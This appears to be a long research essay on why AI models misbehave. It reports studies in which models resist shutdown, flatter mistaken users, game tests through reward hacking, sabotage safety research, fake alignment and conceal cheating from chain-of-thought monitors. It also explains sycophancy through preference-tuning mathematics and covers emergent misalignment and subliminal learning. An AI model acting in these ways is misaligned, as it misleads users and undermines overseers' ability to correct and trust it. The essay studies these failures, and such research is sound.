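The result also depends on the person's judgement. If the person makes the wrong decision with probability e, waiting is worth 6 − 10e, which is better than acting only if e is below 40%. If the robot is 95% sure that the action is good, acting is worth 9 and waiting is worth 9.5 − 10e, so waiting is better only if e is below 5%. When the stakes are equal, as here, the robot should wait only if the person is less likely than the robot to be wrong. A robot that becomes more confident therefore has less reason to defer, even if its confidence is misplaced.

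This is consistent with the Pac-Man count, which allows for goals that favour shutdown. "The Off-Switch Game" describes one such goal, which is to do what a person wants while remaining unsure what that is. It doesn't show how to train a system to have that goal.

### Shutdown tests on language models

In some tests, language models have interfered with attempts to shut them down. Imitation could explain this behaviour, even though the theorem might seem to predict it. These models learned from human writing, which is full of people and fictional machines that try to stay alive, so a model might resist shutdown by copying them, without working out that survival would serve its goal. Training that rewards finishing tasks could also teach a model to get past whatever interrupts it.

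These explanations predict different behaviour. If a model avoids shutdown because it wants to finish a task, it should stop avoiding it when the task would get done anyway, and should accept shutdown when that would help. If it is imitating a familiar story, its behaviour should depend more on how closely the test's wording resembles such stories. Even a model that clearly reasoned about its goal would be only one case, while the theorem is about the share of settings that lead to survival. To test that, researchers would need to train many agents in the same environment with the rewards permuted and count how many avoid shutdown.

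Agents that have never learned from human text would provide cleaner evidence. Turner and colleagues point out that in Atari games, avoiding death helps an agent both to finish the game and to earn a reward for curiosity.

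## Sycophancy and optimization for approval

Copying from text and training on rewards are also rival explanations of sycophancy. A chatbot that tells mistaken users they are right may have learned to do so from text in which people mostly agree with each other. The people who rated its answers may have preferred agreeable ones. Developers may also have trained it so hard for approval that the raters' mild preference became a strong habit in the chatbot. All three explanations can be true, and each depends on a different quantity: how often the model agreed before preference tuning, how much extra reward it gets for agreeing, and how strongly training favours reward.

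### How tuning changes the rate of agreement

The objective in preference tuning with a KL penalty is to maximize average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model, so a smaller β means stronger selection for reward. The optimal model multiplies each answer's original probability by a weight, e^(r/β), where r is the answer's reward, and divides by Z, the starting model's average weight, so that the probabilities add up to 1.

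Let A be 1 if an answer agrees with the user and 0 if it doesn't, and let E₀ be the average over the starting model's answers. The new rate of agreement is E₀[A × e^(r/β)] / Z, and the old one is E₀[A]. Since Z is E₀[e^(r/β)], the difference is

change in agreement = Cov(A, e^(r/β)) / Z,

where Cov is the covariance over the starting model's answers. Z is always positive, so agreement rises exactly when agreeing answers tend to have higher weights. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove this for any measurable feature of an answer, not just agreement. (Their β is the inverse of the one here.)

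Biologists know the same result as part of the *Price equation*, which George Price published in 1970. Let w be the number of offspring an individual leaves, z the size of some trait, such as height, and Δz the average difference between its offspring and itself. Then

change in average trait = [Cov(w, z) + average of (w × Δz)] / (average of w).

In preference tuning, the weight e^(r/β) replaces the number of offspring, and agreement replaces height. The term with Δz drops out because giving an answer more often doesn't change how much it agrees. Real training doesn't follow this exactly, since adjusting a network to favour one answer also changes how likely it is to give others.

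Suppose a model agrees with mistaken users 40% of the time, β is 0.25, and every agreeing answer earns 0.5 more than every correction. An agreeing answer's weight is then e² ≈ 7.4 times as large, and the rate of agreement rises to

(0.4 × 7.4) / (0.4 × 7.4 + 0.6) ≈ 83%.

If agreeing earns 0.5 less, the rate falls to about 8%. Whenever the reward difference is the same for all answers,

log(odds of agreeing after tuning) = log(odds before) + (reward difference) / β,

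where the odds are the rate of agreement divided by the rate of disagreement. The table shows the rate after tuning for a reward difference of 0.5.

| Starting rate and raters' preference | β = 1 | β = 0.25 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40%, raters favour agreement | 52% | 83% | 99% |
| 40%, raters penalize agreement | 29% | 8% | 0.4% |
| 1%, raters favour agreement | 1.6% | 7% | 60% |

Reward modeling usually assumes that raters prefer one answer to another with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the difference in reward. A difference of 0.5 is a modest bias, corresponding to a probability of 62%, so a model can end up agreeing 99% of the time even though raters chose the agreeing answer only 62% of the time.

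Best-of-n sampling uses only the ranking of answers and ignores the size of the score differences. In this example, the best of four answers agrees with the user 87% of the time if every agreeing answer scores even slightly higher than every correction, and 3% of the time if every agreeing answer scores slightly lower.

When rewards vary within each group of answers, average reward can be a poor guide to the effect of strong selection. Suppose all corrections earn 0, while 99% of agreeing answers earn −0.1 and the other 1% earn 2. Agreeing answers earn less on average, and under weak selection (β = 10) the rate of agreement falls slightly, from 40% to 39.8%. Under stronger selection (β = 0.25) it rises to 95%, because the rare answers with a reward of 2 get most of the weight. Shapira and colleagues show that such reversals can happen. They are another example of the heavy-tail problem.

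### Agreement before preference tuning

In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, Perez and colleagues (2022) tested whether models repeat a user's views. An invented user gave a short biography and an opinion, then asked the model a multiple-choice question on the same subject. In Anthropic models of up to 52 billion parameters, the share of answers that matched the user's view rose sharply with model size. Models without preference tuning matched the user's view about as often as tuned ones. Perez and colleagues suggest that base models may learn to agree from websites where people with similar views talk to each other.

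However, a rerun of one of these tests found little or no sycophancy in OpenAI's base models, and only some later, tuned models clearly agreed with the user, according to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026). A base model with 175 billion parameters matched the user's view about 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Restoring the original test's opening words for the answer raised this only to 57%, so the wording of the prompt doesn't explain why the rerun's result differed from the original.

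*Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2023) reports the same kind of test on Google's PaLM models. Agreement rose by 19.8% from 8 to 62 billion parameters, and by another 10% from 62 to 540 billion. *Instruction tuning*, which trains a model on example answers to many tasks, raised agreement by 26% in the smallest model. This training doesn't reward approval, so something else must explain the increase. Wei and colleagues suggest that the examples didn't teach the models to distinguish a user's opinions from instructions.

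They also wrote 2,500 false sums, such as 1 + 1 = 956446. All but the smallest instruction-tuned model rejected nearly all of them when the user gave no opinion. When the user claimed to be a mathematics professor and said the sum was correct, the models mostly agreed.

Wei and colleagues then trained the models further on true and false claims, each paired with a user's opinion that was unrelated to whether the claim was true. They left out claims that a model couldn't already judge, since these would have taught it to agree or disagree at random. After this training, the larger models rejected almost all the false sums whatever the user believed, but the smallest began to accept all of them. On questions of opinion, where no answer is correct, agreement with the user fell by 4.7% to 10%.

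Yao and colleagues resolve part of the conflict between these studies by separating two behaviours. They tested 13 versions of open models from five families, at different stages of training, mostly on questions with four options. In one test they put a claim such as "I think the answer is B" before the question and measured how far the claim moved the model's log-odds towards B. This shift is more informative than whether the answer changes, because a confident model may keep its answer even if the claim influences it strongly.

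Every base model shifted towards the option named in the claim, and did so more when the speaker was a professor than when it was a stranger who was usually wrong. Yao and colleagues made ten such comparisons between speakers and wordings in each model family and dataset. In 196 of 200 cases, the direction was the same in the base model and its final descendant. But the sentence "One of the listed options is B" had between half and all of the effect of the professor's claim, so some of this shift isn't deference to anyone.

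In the other test, the user replied to a correct answer with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." The base models mostly kept their answers. The final chat models dropped more than half of the correct answers they had held loosely and between 6% and 52% of those they had held most firmly. Yao and colleagues conclude that how often models drop an answer is unrelated to how firmly they hold it. Their results for this objection contradict that, though the claim is nearly true of some models when the user names another option.

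The tendency to give way to an objection therefore arose in training after the base model, but not always from preference tuning. In the Tülu-3 family, the version trained only on example answers gave way most, and preference tuning reduced the tendency. In the OLMo-2 family, the tendency grew at every stage. Example answers can teach a model to back down if the people or models that wrote them back down. The study mainly used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and looked only at the letter they chose, so a model that reasons before answering might behave differently.

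### What raters prefer

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) found sycophancy in all five assistants it tested, which came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants praised a poem or argument more if the user said they liked it. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions when the user challenged its answer. A wrong suggestion from the user lowered accuracy by up to 27%, even when the user added that they weren't sure.

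Sharma and colleagues tested whether raters had encouraged sycophancy, using 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's preference data. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and whether they matched the user's beliefs. A statistical model then predicted from these features which answer the rater had chosen. It was right on 71.3% of new pairs, about as often as a reward model with 52 billion parameters. No single feature changed the probability of choosing an answer by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though raters also favoured truthful answers.

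A preference of this size can still matter after training. If agreeing raises an answer's chance of winning from 50% to 56%, it adds about 0.24 to the reward. At β = 0.25, training on that reward would raise the rate of agreement from 40% to 64%.

Agreement isn't always a fault, since users are often right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) therefore used a language model to judge both how far each answer in three preference datasets agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. The gap in the table is the share of pairs where the preferred answer was more agreeable minus the share where it was less agreeable.

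| Dataset | More agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Gap | Gap for invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and often strongest where agreement is appropriate. This weakens the claim that raters in general like flattery, but the figure of +23.4 for Chatbot Arena, where ordinary users vote on answers, shows that some do in some circumstances. The datasets differ in their raters, questions and instructions, so we can't tell from comparing them which of these matters most. A model might also learn to agree from cases where the user was right, and then agree when the user is wrong.

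Shapira and colleagues directly measured the difference in reward between answers that agree with a mistaken user and answers that correct the mistake. For each question, they had a model write 64 answers of each kind, and they scored all of them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on about 30% to 40% of questions, and the corrections scored higher on the rest.

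How often raters choose agreeing answers isn't enough to predict the sign of the average reward difference. Suppose agreeing answers win 60% of the comparisons in nine pairs out of ten and 1% in the tenth. They win 54% overall, but the average reward difference is about −0.1, because a reward model fits a 99-to-1 loss with a very large negative difference.

### Stronger optimization and the GPT-4o update

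Reward models can therefore increase or decrease agreement. Shapira and colleagues sorted questions by whether agreeing or corrective answers earned more reward on average, then applied best-of-n sampling. As n grew, agreement rose on questions where agreeing answers earned more and fell on those where corrections did.

When Sharma and colleagues optimized answers with the reward model used for Claude 2, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased. They then used the same reward model to score answers as if the user had explicitly requested the truth. Best-of-n sampling with these scores gave more truthful answers. The optimizer and the starting model were the same, so the difference came from the reward.

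The judge can also be a language model. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had one language model write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness, then trained a small model on the scores another language model gave using those instructions. The instructions for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong." After 1,000 steps, models trained to show these values wrongly agreed with users 39.9% of the time on average, compared with 36.9% for models trained on the opposite values. The rate was higher for all 20 values, but the researchers had picked them because they seemed likely to encourage sycophancy. When they chose 20 values at random, some raised the rate and others lowered it.

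The best-known failure in public use began on April 25, 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began rolling back the update three days later.

The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the changes weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update* reports that the memory feature, which lets ChatGPT use earlier conversations, made the effect stronger.

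Changing how rewards are weighted can reverse the direction of training even if each reward stays the same. Suppose the main reward scores agreeing with a mistaken user 0.5 lower than correcting them, and the thumbs reward scores it 0.5 higher. If the main reward has 80% of the weight, agreement earns 0.3 less overall, and at β = 0.25 a model that began by agreeing 40% of the time ends at 17%. If the main reward has only 40% of the weight, agreement earns 0.1 more and the model ends at 50%.

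OpenAI's tests before the launch had the same flaw as the new reward, since both relied on users' approval. Some testers thought the model seemed slightly "off", but, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, the company released it because users in a trial had rated it well. The explanation is OpenAI's own, and finding out how much the thumbs reward contributed would require retraining the model without it.

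Shapira and colleagues conjecture that bias towards agreement is strongest when the person who asks a question also rates the answer, because raters who share the user's mistake will prefer answers that repeat it. ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings work this way, but the conjecture remains untested.

Shapira and colleagues also derive a correction, which subtracts a penalty from the reward of answers that agree with a false belief. In the example with a reward difference of 0.5, the right penalty is 0.5, and agreement stays at its original 40%. The penalty prevents tuning from making sycophancy worse but doesn't remove the sycophancy already in the starting model. It also requires a reliable detector of agreement, which is another proxy that training may exploit.

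### Newer models

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 3,298 messages from invented users. The rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%. All 14 are commercial or open chat models tuned after their initial training, so such tuning evidently doesn't determine how sycophantic a model will be.

Models agreed more when they had clues about what the user wanted to hear. On average, they agreed 34% of the time when the user seemed unwilling to accept disagreement and 14% when the user seemed open to it. Putting a one-paragraph profile of the user before the message raised the average rate by 7 percentage points. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else had little effect. The models weren't retrained between these conditions, so they must already have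 learned to adapt their answers to the user.

The evidence that more capable models are more sycophantic is mixed. Wei and colleagues suggest that larger models may simply be better at working out which option matches the user's view. In *Internal Reasoning vs. External Control* (2026), stronger models followed wrong hints on hard mathematics problems more often than GPT-3.5, which never did. GPT-3.5 followed them 24% to 32% of the time on easier problems, so it was probably unable to use the hints on the hard ones. In the eight failures the paper examined from the strongest model, the model typically reached the right answer, noted that the hint was wrong, and then gave the hint as its answer.

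Some tests measure obedience as well as agreement. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which models complied with illogical medical requests up to 100% of the time. A model might write what a user asks for without endorsing it, so this figure isn't comparable with the rates above.

### Yes-men and recommender systems

Canice Prendergast's *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993) predicts similar behaviour in companies. A manager wants a worker to find something out but can't check the answer objectively, so she compares it with her own impression and pays him more if the two are close. The worker has his own evidence but also some idea of what she thinks, so he can earn more by moving his report towards her view.

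For example, let the worker's evidence, w, and the manager's impression, m, each equal the truth plus an independent, normally distributed error with variance 1. Let the worker's guess about her impression, v, equal m plus another such error. If he knows nothing else, then

- his best estimate of the truth is (2w + v) / 3;
- the report most likely to please her is (w + 2v) / 3.

A worker who knows exactly what his manager thinks does best by repeating it, so he has no reason to gather evidence. If he has no idea what she thinks, he does best by reporting his own evidence. Prendergast concludes that companies face a trade-off between rewarding effort and getting honest reports, and that weaker incentives may serve them better. His result is theoretical, but it doesn't require a language model or a manager who enjoys flattery.

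Recommender systems also optimize people's reactions, with different results. YouTube once favoured videos that drew many clicks, which rewarded misleading titles and thumbnails because viewers click before they know whether a video is good. In 2012 it began to favour watch time instead. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli et al., 2025) compared Twitter's engagement-based ranking with a chronological one. The engagement-based ranking showed more angry and hostile posts, and users did not prefer the political posts it chose.

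The covariance equation covers these cases too, since a ranking that favours clicks or replies will show more of whatever attracts them. Optimizing for reactions doesn't always produce flattery, because a misleading thumbnail or an insult to the other side can also attract them. Large recommender systems usually contain neural networks, so they show only that this drift doesn't require a language model to write the content.

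### Judges who cannot check the truth

The chat format seems to matter little. Yao and colleagues ran base models with chat formatting and chat models without it, and the formatting neither created nor removed either behaviour. A system does need some clue to the judge's opinion, which a chatbot gets whenever users state their views.

The starting model affects how much selection it takes to produce sycophancy. A model that has learned to imitate agreeable people starts out more sycophantic, but sycophancy can also develop without human text. A system that tries answers at random will sometimes agree with a mistaken judge by chance, and training can then reinforce those answers. If the system never agrees with a mistaken judge, there are no such answers to reinforce.

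Optimization can increase or decrease agreement, depending on the labels. If raters know the truth and reward corrections, training on their labels will reduce sycophancy, and stronger optimization will reduce it further. The positive gaps in Anthropic's data and Chatbot Arena depend on the raters and questions involved, so we shouldn't expect the same figures elsewhere.

Sycophancy should recur when judges can't check the truth, even if they dislike flattery. Suppose a judge tries to reward correct answers and is right about 90% of questions. She can only check an answer against her own belief, so she also rewards agreement on the 10% she gets wrong. If a system can tell what she believes and training has fully optimized it for her approval, it will always give the answer she believes and be right 90% of the time.

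Training for approval makes a system more accurate if it would have been right only 70% of the time on its own, but less accurate if it would have been right 97% of the time, and the judge can't detect the decline. Such training can therefore improve accuracy for years, then start to reduce it once systems know more than their judges.

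## Findings that depend on training on human text

In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that training a language model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly on unrelated subjects too, an effect they called *emergent misalignment*. For example, a model started praising Nazis after some extra training on unsafe code. This is much harder to explain without human text than sycophancy, which a system could learn without having read anything if a mistaken judge rewarded it for agreeing.

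### From insecure code to broad misbehaviour

Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on programming answers containing security flaws that were neither requested nor disclosed. The model then gave malicious advice and argued for enslaving humans. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the model misbehaved in about 20% of its answers to eight questions, which Betley and colleagues had picked afterwards because they showed interesting behaviour. The fairer estimate is 6%, the rate on 48 questions chosen in advance.

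Training on secure code did not have this effect. Training on the same kind of insecure code apparently didn't either when the user asked for it for educational purposes. The effect therefore seemed to depend partly on the model's apparent reason for writing insecure code.

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and 12 open models of 4 to 671 billion parameters. They asked each model to complete 240 sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". After training on secure code, the largest model wrote that it would end the friendship. After training on insecure code, it wrote that it would find the person, make them beg for their life and shoot them.

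The effect appeared again in GPT-4o, but it was statistically significant in both training runs for only two of the 12 open models. Those two models each have more than 200 billion parameters. All 12 had learned from human text, so learning from human text is not sufficient to produce the effect.

Smaller models are more vulnerable to other kinds of data. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) trained four models of 7 to 27 billion parameters on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. On the original eight questions, 17% to 35% of the answers were misaligned. After training on good advice from the same fields, the rate was at most 0.4%.

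*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes evidence that these rates change substantially when researchers score the same answers with a different judge or threshold. The effect also depends on details of the training data. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost at once, largely because the good and bad examples differed in length. Once the researchers equalized the lengths, they could make the models misaligned and aligned again repeatedly.

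### Inferring a character

Owain Evans, one of Betley's co-authors, gave the leading explanation in an interview with Qureshi (2026). A chatbot's answers come from a model simulating an assistant, and the model has learned from text what sorts of character exist. Training the assistant to write sneaky, unsafe code shifts the simulation toward a character who would write it. A generally malicious character is more plausible than one who is kind and honest except when writing Python.

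Bayes' rule gives a simple version of this argument. Suppose the model starts with the probabilities in the second column of the table. A helpful character writes unsafe code by accident 1% of the time, and the other two characters write it half the time. If a user requests unsafe code for a class, all three characters provide it half the time. The last two columns come from multiplying each starting probability by the chance that the character would write three unsafe answers, then rescaling the results to add up to 100%.

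| Character | At the start | After three unsafe answers nobody requested | After three unsafe answers requested for a class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful about everything | 99% | under 0.1% | 99% |
| Malicious about everything | 0.9% | 90% | 0.9% |
| Helpful except when writing code | 0.1% | 10% | 0.1% |

The last two characters are equally likely to give the unsafe answers, so the malicious one stays nine times as likely as the other, however many of these answers the model is trained on. That ratio comes entirely from the earlier training text. If that text had contained more assistants who were bad only at code, the same training would have produced a fault limited to code. This is goal misgeneralization with an inductive bias learned from the earlier text.

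An experiment that Evans describes to Qureshi is especially hard to explain unless the model had already learned about the world from human text. His team trained a model on 90 harmless facts about a person, such as a favourite composer. Each was true of Adolf Hitler, but no single fact was enough to identify him. The model began calling itself Hitler and expressing his political views, which it must have already known because the training data left them out.

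Some evidence also comes from inside the models. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) identifies a pattern of activity in GPT-4o that can push it towards misalignment. The pretraining documents that activate this pattern most strongly quote morally questionable characters. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that activated similar patterns in open models and found many stories about villains and domination.

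However, training on those documents did not make the models reliably misaligned. In the cleaned-up versions, at most 4.6% of answers were misaligned, and in that case about a third were incoherent. Vetter and colleagues then had a language model write new questions and answers based on the same documents. Training on these produced misalignment rates of up to 10.4%, with fewer than 10% of answers incoherent. Training the same model on questions and answers based on random documents produced a misalignment rate of 4%.

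Vetter and colleagues suggest that narrow training may attach an existing character to the assistant's role, which a story about a villain doesn't do. But a language model wrote the new questions and answers, and not the documents, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of format from the effect of authorship. Every dataset known to cause emergent misalignment came from a language model, so human text may supply the characters but be ineffective at making the assistant adopt them.

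### Objections to the character explanation

In the Bayesian example, broad misbehaviour should increase along with the habit of writing unsafe code. Schreiber and Goldstein found instead that models had learned an average of 93% of the coding task before misalignment became detectable. Those models seem to have learned a narrow habit first and changed more broadly only with further training. Evans accepts that neural networks can learn very specific behaviours without generalizing them, and says nobody has fully explained why these models generalize so widely.

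Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) reject the idea that the model adopts a generally evil character in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They used the model's internal activity before the narrow training to measure how close each of 822 test prompts was to the training data. The closer a prompt was, the worse the model's answers became after training, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and badness. This correlation was calculated from averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, at whichever layer of the network gave the best result, so single answers are less predictable than it suggests.

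When they simply instructed four models to be evil, the average correlation was close to zero. They take this as evidence that narrow training does something different. But the correlation was −0.66 in one model and +0.69 in another.

Li and colleagues also rewrote harmful advice as code, and insecure code as advice, without changing the content, which reduced misalignment by about half on average. A person who judged the author's character from the content alone would be less influenced by the format.

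Their account still depends on what the models learned before the narrow training, most of it from text. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) could predict from the base model's activity how misaligned a model's answer to a question would be after narrow training. The two sides therefore disagree more about whether that earlier knowledge is organized around characters than about whether it matters.

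A character that appears only in certain contexts would fit both accounts. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers when a user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. They also retested the educational control, GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code with a stated educational purpose. The stated purpose had confined misalignment to prompts that resembled the training data, but had not prevented it.

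### When cheating spreads

Researchers at Anthropic found emergent misalignment in a more realistic setting in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., November 2025). They trained a model with reinforcement learning on programming tasks it could pass by cheating. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* reports that the model also pretended to be aligned, cooperated with malicious goals and took actions resembling sabotage. According to Evans, the model tried to sabotage the code when the researchers used it to help with their own safety research.

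A flawed test is enough to explain why the model learned to cheat, even without considering its training on human text. A flawed test also explains why GenProg produced a program that deleted the correct answers.

The spread from cheating to sabotage needs a different explanation, because sabotaging safety research earned no reward on the programming tasks. GenProg's program didn't damage other projects after deleting the files. Something must connect cheating to sabotage, and human writing does so constantly. People who cheat in one way are often dishonest in others, and stories exaggerate this.

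Some cheating could spread from one task to another even without training on human text. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes an experiment in which Denison and colleagues trained models on tasks that became progressively easier to exploit in serious ways. Models that succeeded at mild gaming became more likely to tamper with their own reward later. An agent that had never read anything might learn this too, since looking for weaknesses in the scorer earns reward on every such task. This could explain why cheating leads to more cheating, but not why a model would commit sabotage that earns no reward.

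Changing the training instructions is a good way to test whether a behaviour's meaning affects what a model learns from it. In *inoculation prompting*, developers tell the model during training that a bad behaviour, such as exploiting the tests, is acceptable. The model still learns to cheat, but cheating with permission is no longer a sign of bad character. In an experiment that Schreiber and Goldstein cite, the technique reduced emergent misalignment in GPT-4.1-mini from about 20% to about 3%. A flawed reward can't explain this drop, because permission to cheat doesn't change which behaviour the training favours.

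Dubiński and colleagues report that Anthropic has used the method in training its own models. Their experiments suggest that it can hide some of the problem. Their inoculated models behaved well on ordinary prompts, but the permission could bring the misbehaviour back, as could instructions that resembled it in form, even some with the opposite meaning. Evidently the models had learned to respond partly to the permission's wording and not only to its meaning. Training on answers that the model had written itself, or that included reasoning, weakened this effect without removing it.

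### Learning how AI is expected to behave

Human text also contains a lot about AI, much of it pessimistic. If a model learns from this text how an AI assistant is supposed to act, warnings about misaligned AI could help make the model misaligned. Researchers call this *self-fulfilling misalignment*.

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea by training four models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. One learned from ordinary web text, and another from web text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two learned from ordinary text plus millions of artificial documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced a dilemma. The AI systems chose the aligned action in one model's documents and the misaligned action in the other's. The table shows how often each base model, when told that it was an AI assistant, chose the misaligned action over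 the aligned one. The artificial documents covered the situations in the first set of questions but not those in the second.

| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus misaligned AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus aligned AIs | 9% | 6% |

Choosing at random would give 50%, so the model trained on extra documents about misaligned AI had no overall preference for misaligned actions. Those documents also had no effect on the second set of questions. The evidence that good examples help is much stronger, though Tice and colleagues trained each model only once. Only the comparison between the first two rows tests human writing about AI, because language models wrote the extra documents. It suggests that ordinary writing about AI makes models choose worse actions.

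Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same further training on example conversations and preferences. When the models were also told to be helpful, honest and harmless, the one trained on text about aligned AIs still chose misaligned actions less often than the one trained on ordinary text (9% of the time, compared with 34%). But the model trained on text about misaligned AIs now also did better than the one trained on ordinary text, contrary to the hypothesis. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to correct in later training.

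In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a test on a larger model, similar in size to the company's reasoning model o4-mini. After the usual training on text, the researchers trained one copy on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about aligned AIs, a second on the same number about misaligned AIs, and a third on neither. They then used reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and similar tasks to teach all three to reason, without any safety training.

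On Tice and colleagues' questions, the three copies ranked as expected, but the differences were smaller. In more realistic conversations, the copy trained on documents about aligned AIs and the copy trained on documents about misaligned AIs mostly behaved alike, and both did at least as well as the third. On tasks where the model acted over many steps, such as programming problems that it could pass only by cheating, the three copies' average scores did not differ significantly. OpenAI concludes that the documents' effect fades as the situation becomes less like the ones they describe, and that further reinforcement learning matters more.

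The amount of text is unlikely to explain the difference by itself. OpenAI used about 340 million tokens (words or pieces of words), while Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit in their smaller models from about 500 million, added near the end of training on text. OpenAI acknowledges that its larger model may need more. A system that is first trained on text and then learns mostly from reward may keep few of the habits it picked up from stories about AI.

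### Reasoning that people can read

Many recent language models write out intermediate steps, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. People can often read these steps because the model writes them in a language it learned from human text. A program that passed lists of numbers from one step to the next might solve the same problems without leaving anything a person could read, and so might a language model whose developers let it do its intermediate work in numbers.

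Readable reasoning has already been useful. When OpenAI reproduced emergent misalignment, a model wrote that it needed to adopt a "bad boy persona". Evans describes how Anthropic's model, asked about its goals, wrote privately that it wanted as much reward as possible and that people wouldn't like this, then answered that its goal was to be helpful. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* summarizes work by Baker and colleagues, who caught more cheating on programming tasks by monitoring a model's reasoning than by monitoring only its actions. Even a weaker model could sometimes do the monitoring.

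But a model's written reasoning can leave out what influenced its answer. The same survey describes experiments by Chen and colleagues in which models often used hints without mentioning them. Reinforcement learning made the models use hints more often, without a matching increase in how often they mentioned them.

Baker and colleagues also found that when they included the monitor in training, models could learn to keep cheating without revealing the intent in their chain of thought. Optimization explains this without reference to human text, because the monitor's verdict had become a proxy for honest behaviour and training selected reasoning that satisfied it. Training on human text makes a chain of thought readable, but selecting reasoning for how it looks can make it misleading in any system.

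### Removing the text or the transformer

A system trained without human text could still learn to exploit a flawed test, and perhaps to look for flaws in other tests. It would have no stories about AI to imitate, and nothing in its training would connect insecure code with Nazism. Its reasoning would be readable only if its designers made it so.

Something like emergent misalignment might occur even without human text if the system learned from the behaviour of many different agents. Suppose a program learns to predict chess moves from the games of thousands of players, and further training then makes it play one opening carelessly. If careless openings usually come from weak players, it may start playing endgames badly too. The character explanation therefore requires data in which traits tend to go together and a learner that can infer one trait from another. Human text is the richest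 known source of such data.

A model can also pass on a trait through data that has no meaningful connection to that trait. Evans describes a model that preferred owls and generated sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too, especially if both had started from the same base model. Similar effects occur in tiny neural networks, so a network that was never trained on text might acquire unwanted traits this way. But this kind of transfer depends on how networks store what they learn, so it wouldn't produce the particular mixture of vices that a model learns from human writing.

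Replacing the transformer while keeping the text should change much less, since none of these explanations involves attention. The new system would still have to be good enough at learning from text. A program that predicts each word from the previous three could be trained on the same text and write the same insecure code, but it couldn't form an impression of the author that affected its answer to a question about dinner guests. None of these experiments compares a transformer with a different design trained on the same text. Schreiber and Goldstein's results, which varied greatly among models of different sizes, suggest that such a comparison should use systems that predict text about equally well.

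## Findings that depend on neural networks or on the transformer

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a model came to prefer owls after training on numbers that contained nothing about owls, an effect they named *subliminal learning*. Human text can therefore explain only part of the result. The rest depends on how neural networks learn, and the paper's explanation relies on gradient descent. Other findings about the inside of a network require a layer that represents more features than it has dimensions, and a few require the transformer's attention mechanism.

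### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Researchers call the model with the trait the *teacher* and the model trained on its numbers the *student*. They discard any teacher answer that contains anything besides numbers, so the trait can't pass through words.

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem about teachers and students that start from the same weights. A small enough gradient step towards the teacher's outputs, on any inputs at all, can't move the student away from the teacher. To see why, let d be the small change that training made to the teacher's weights. The teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by about Jd, where the matrix J records how strongly each output responds to each weight. A gradient step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by s = ηJᵀJd, where η is the step size. The overlap between the two changes is

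d · s = η|Jd|² ≥ 0.

A square can't be negative, so the student moves in the teacher's direction or not at all. *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment* (2026) describes the theorem as a guarantee of transfer, which is slightly too strong because the overlap can be zero.

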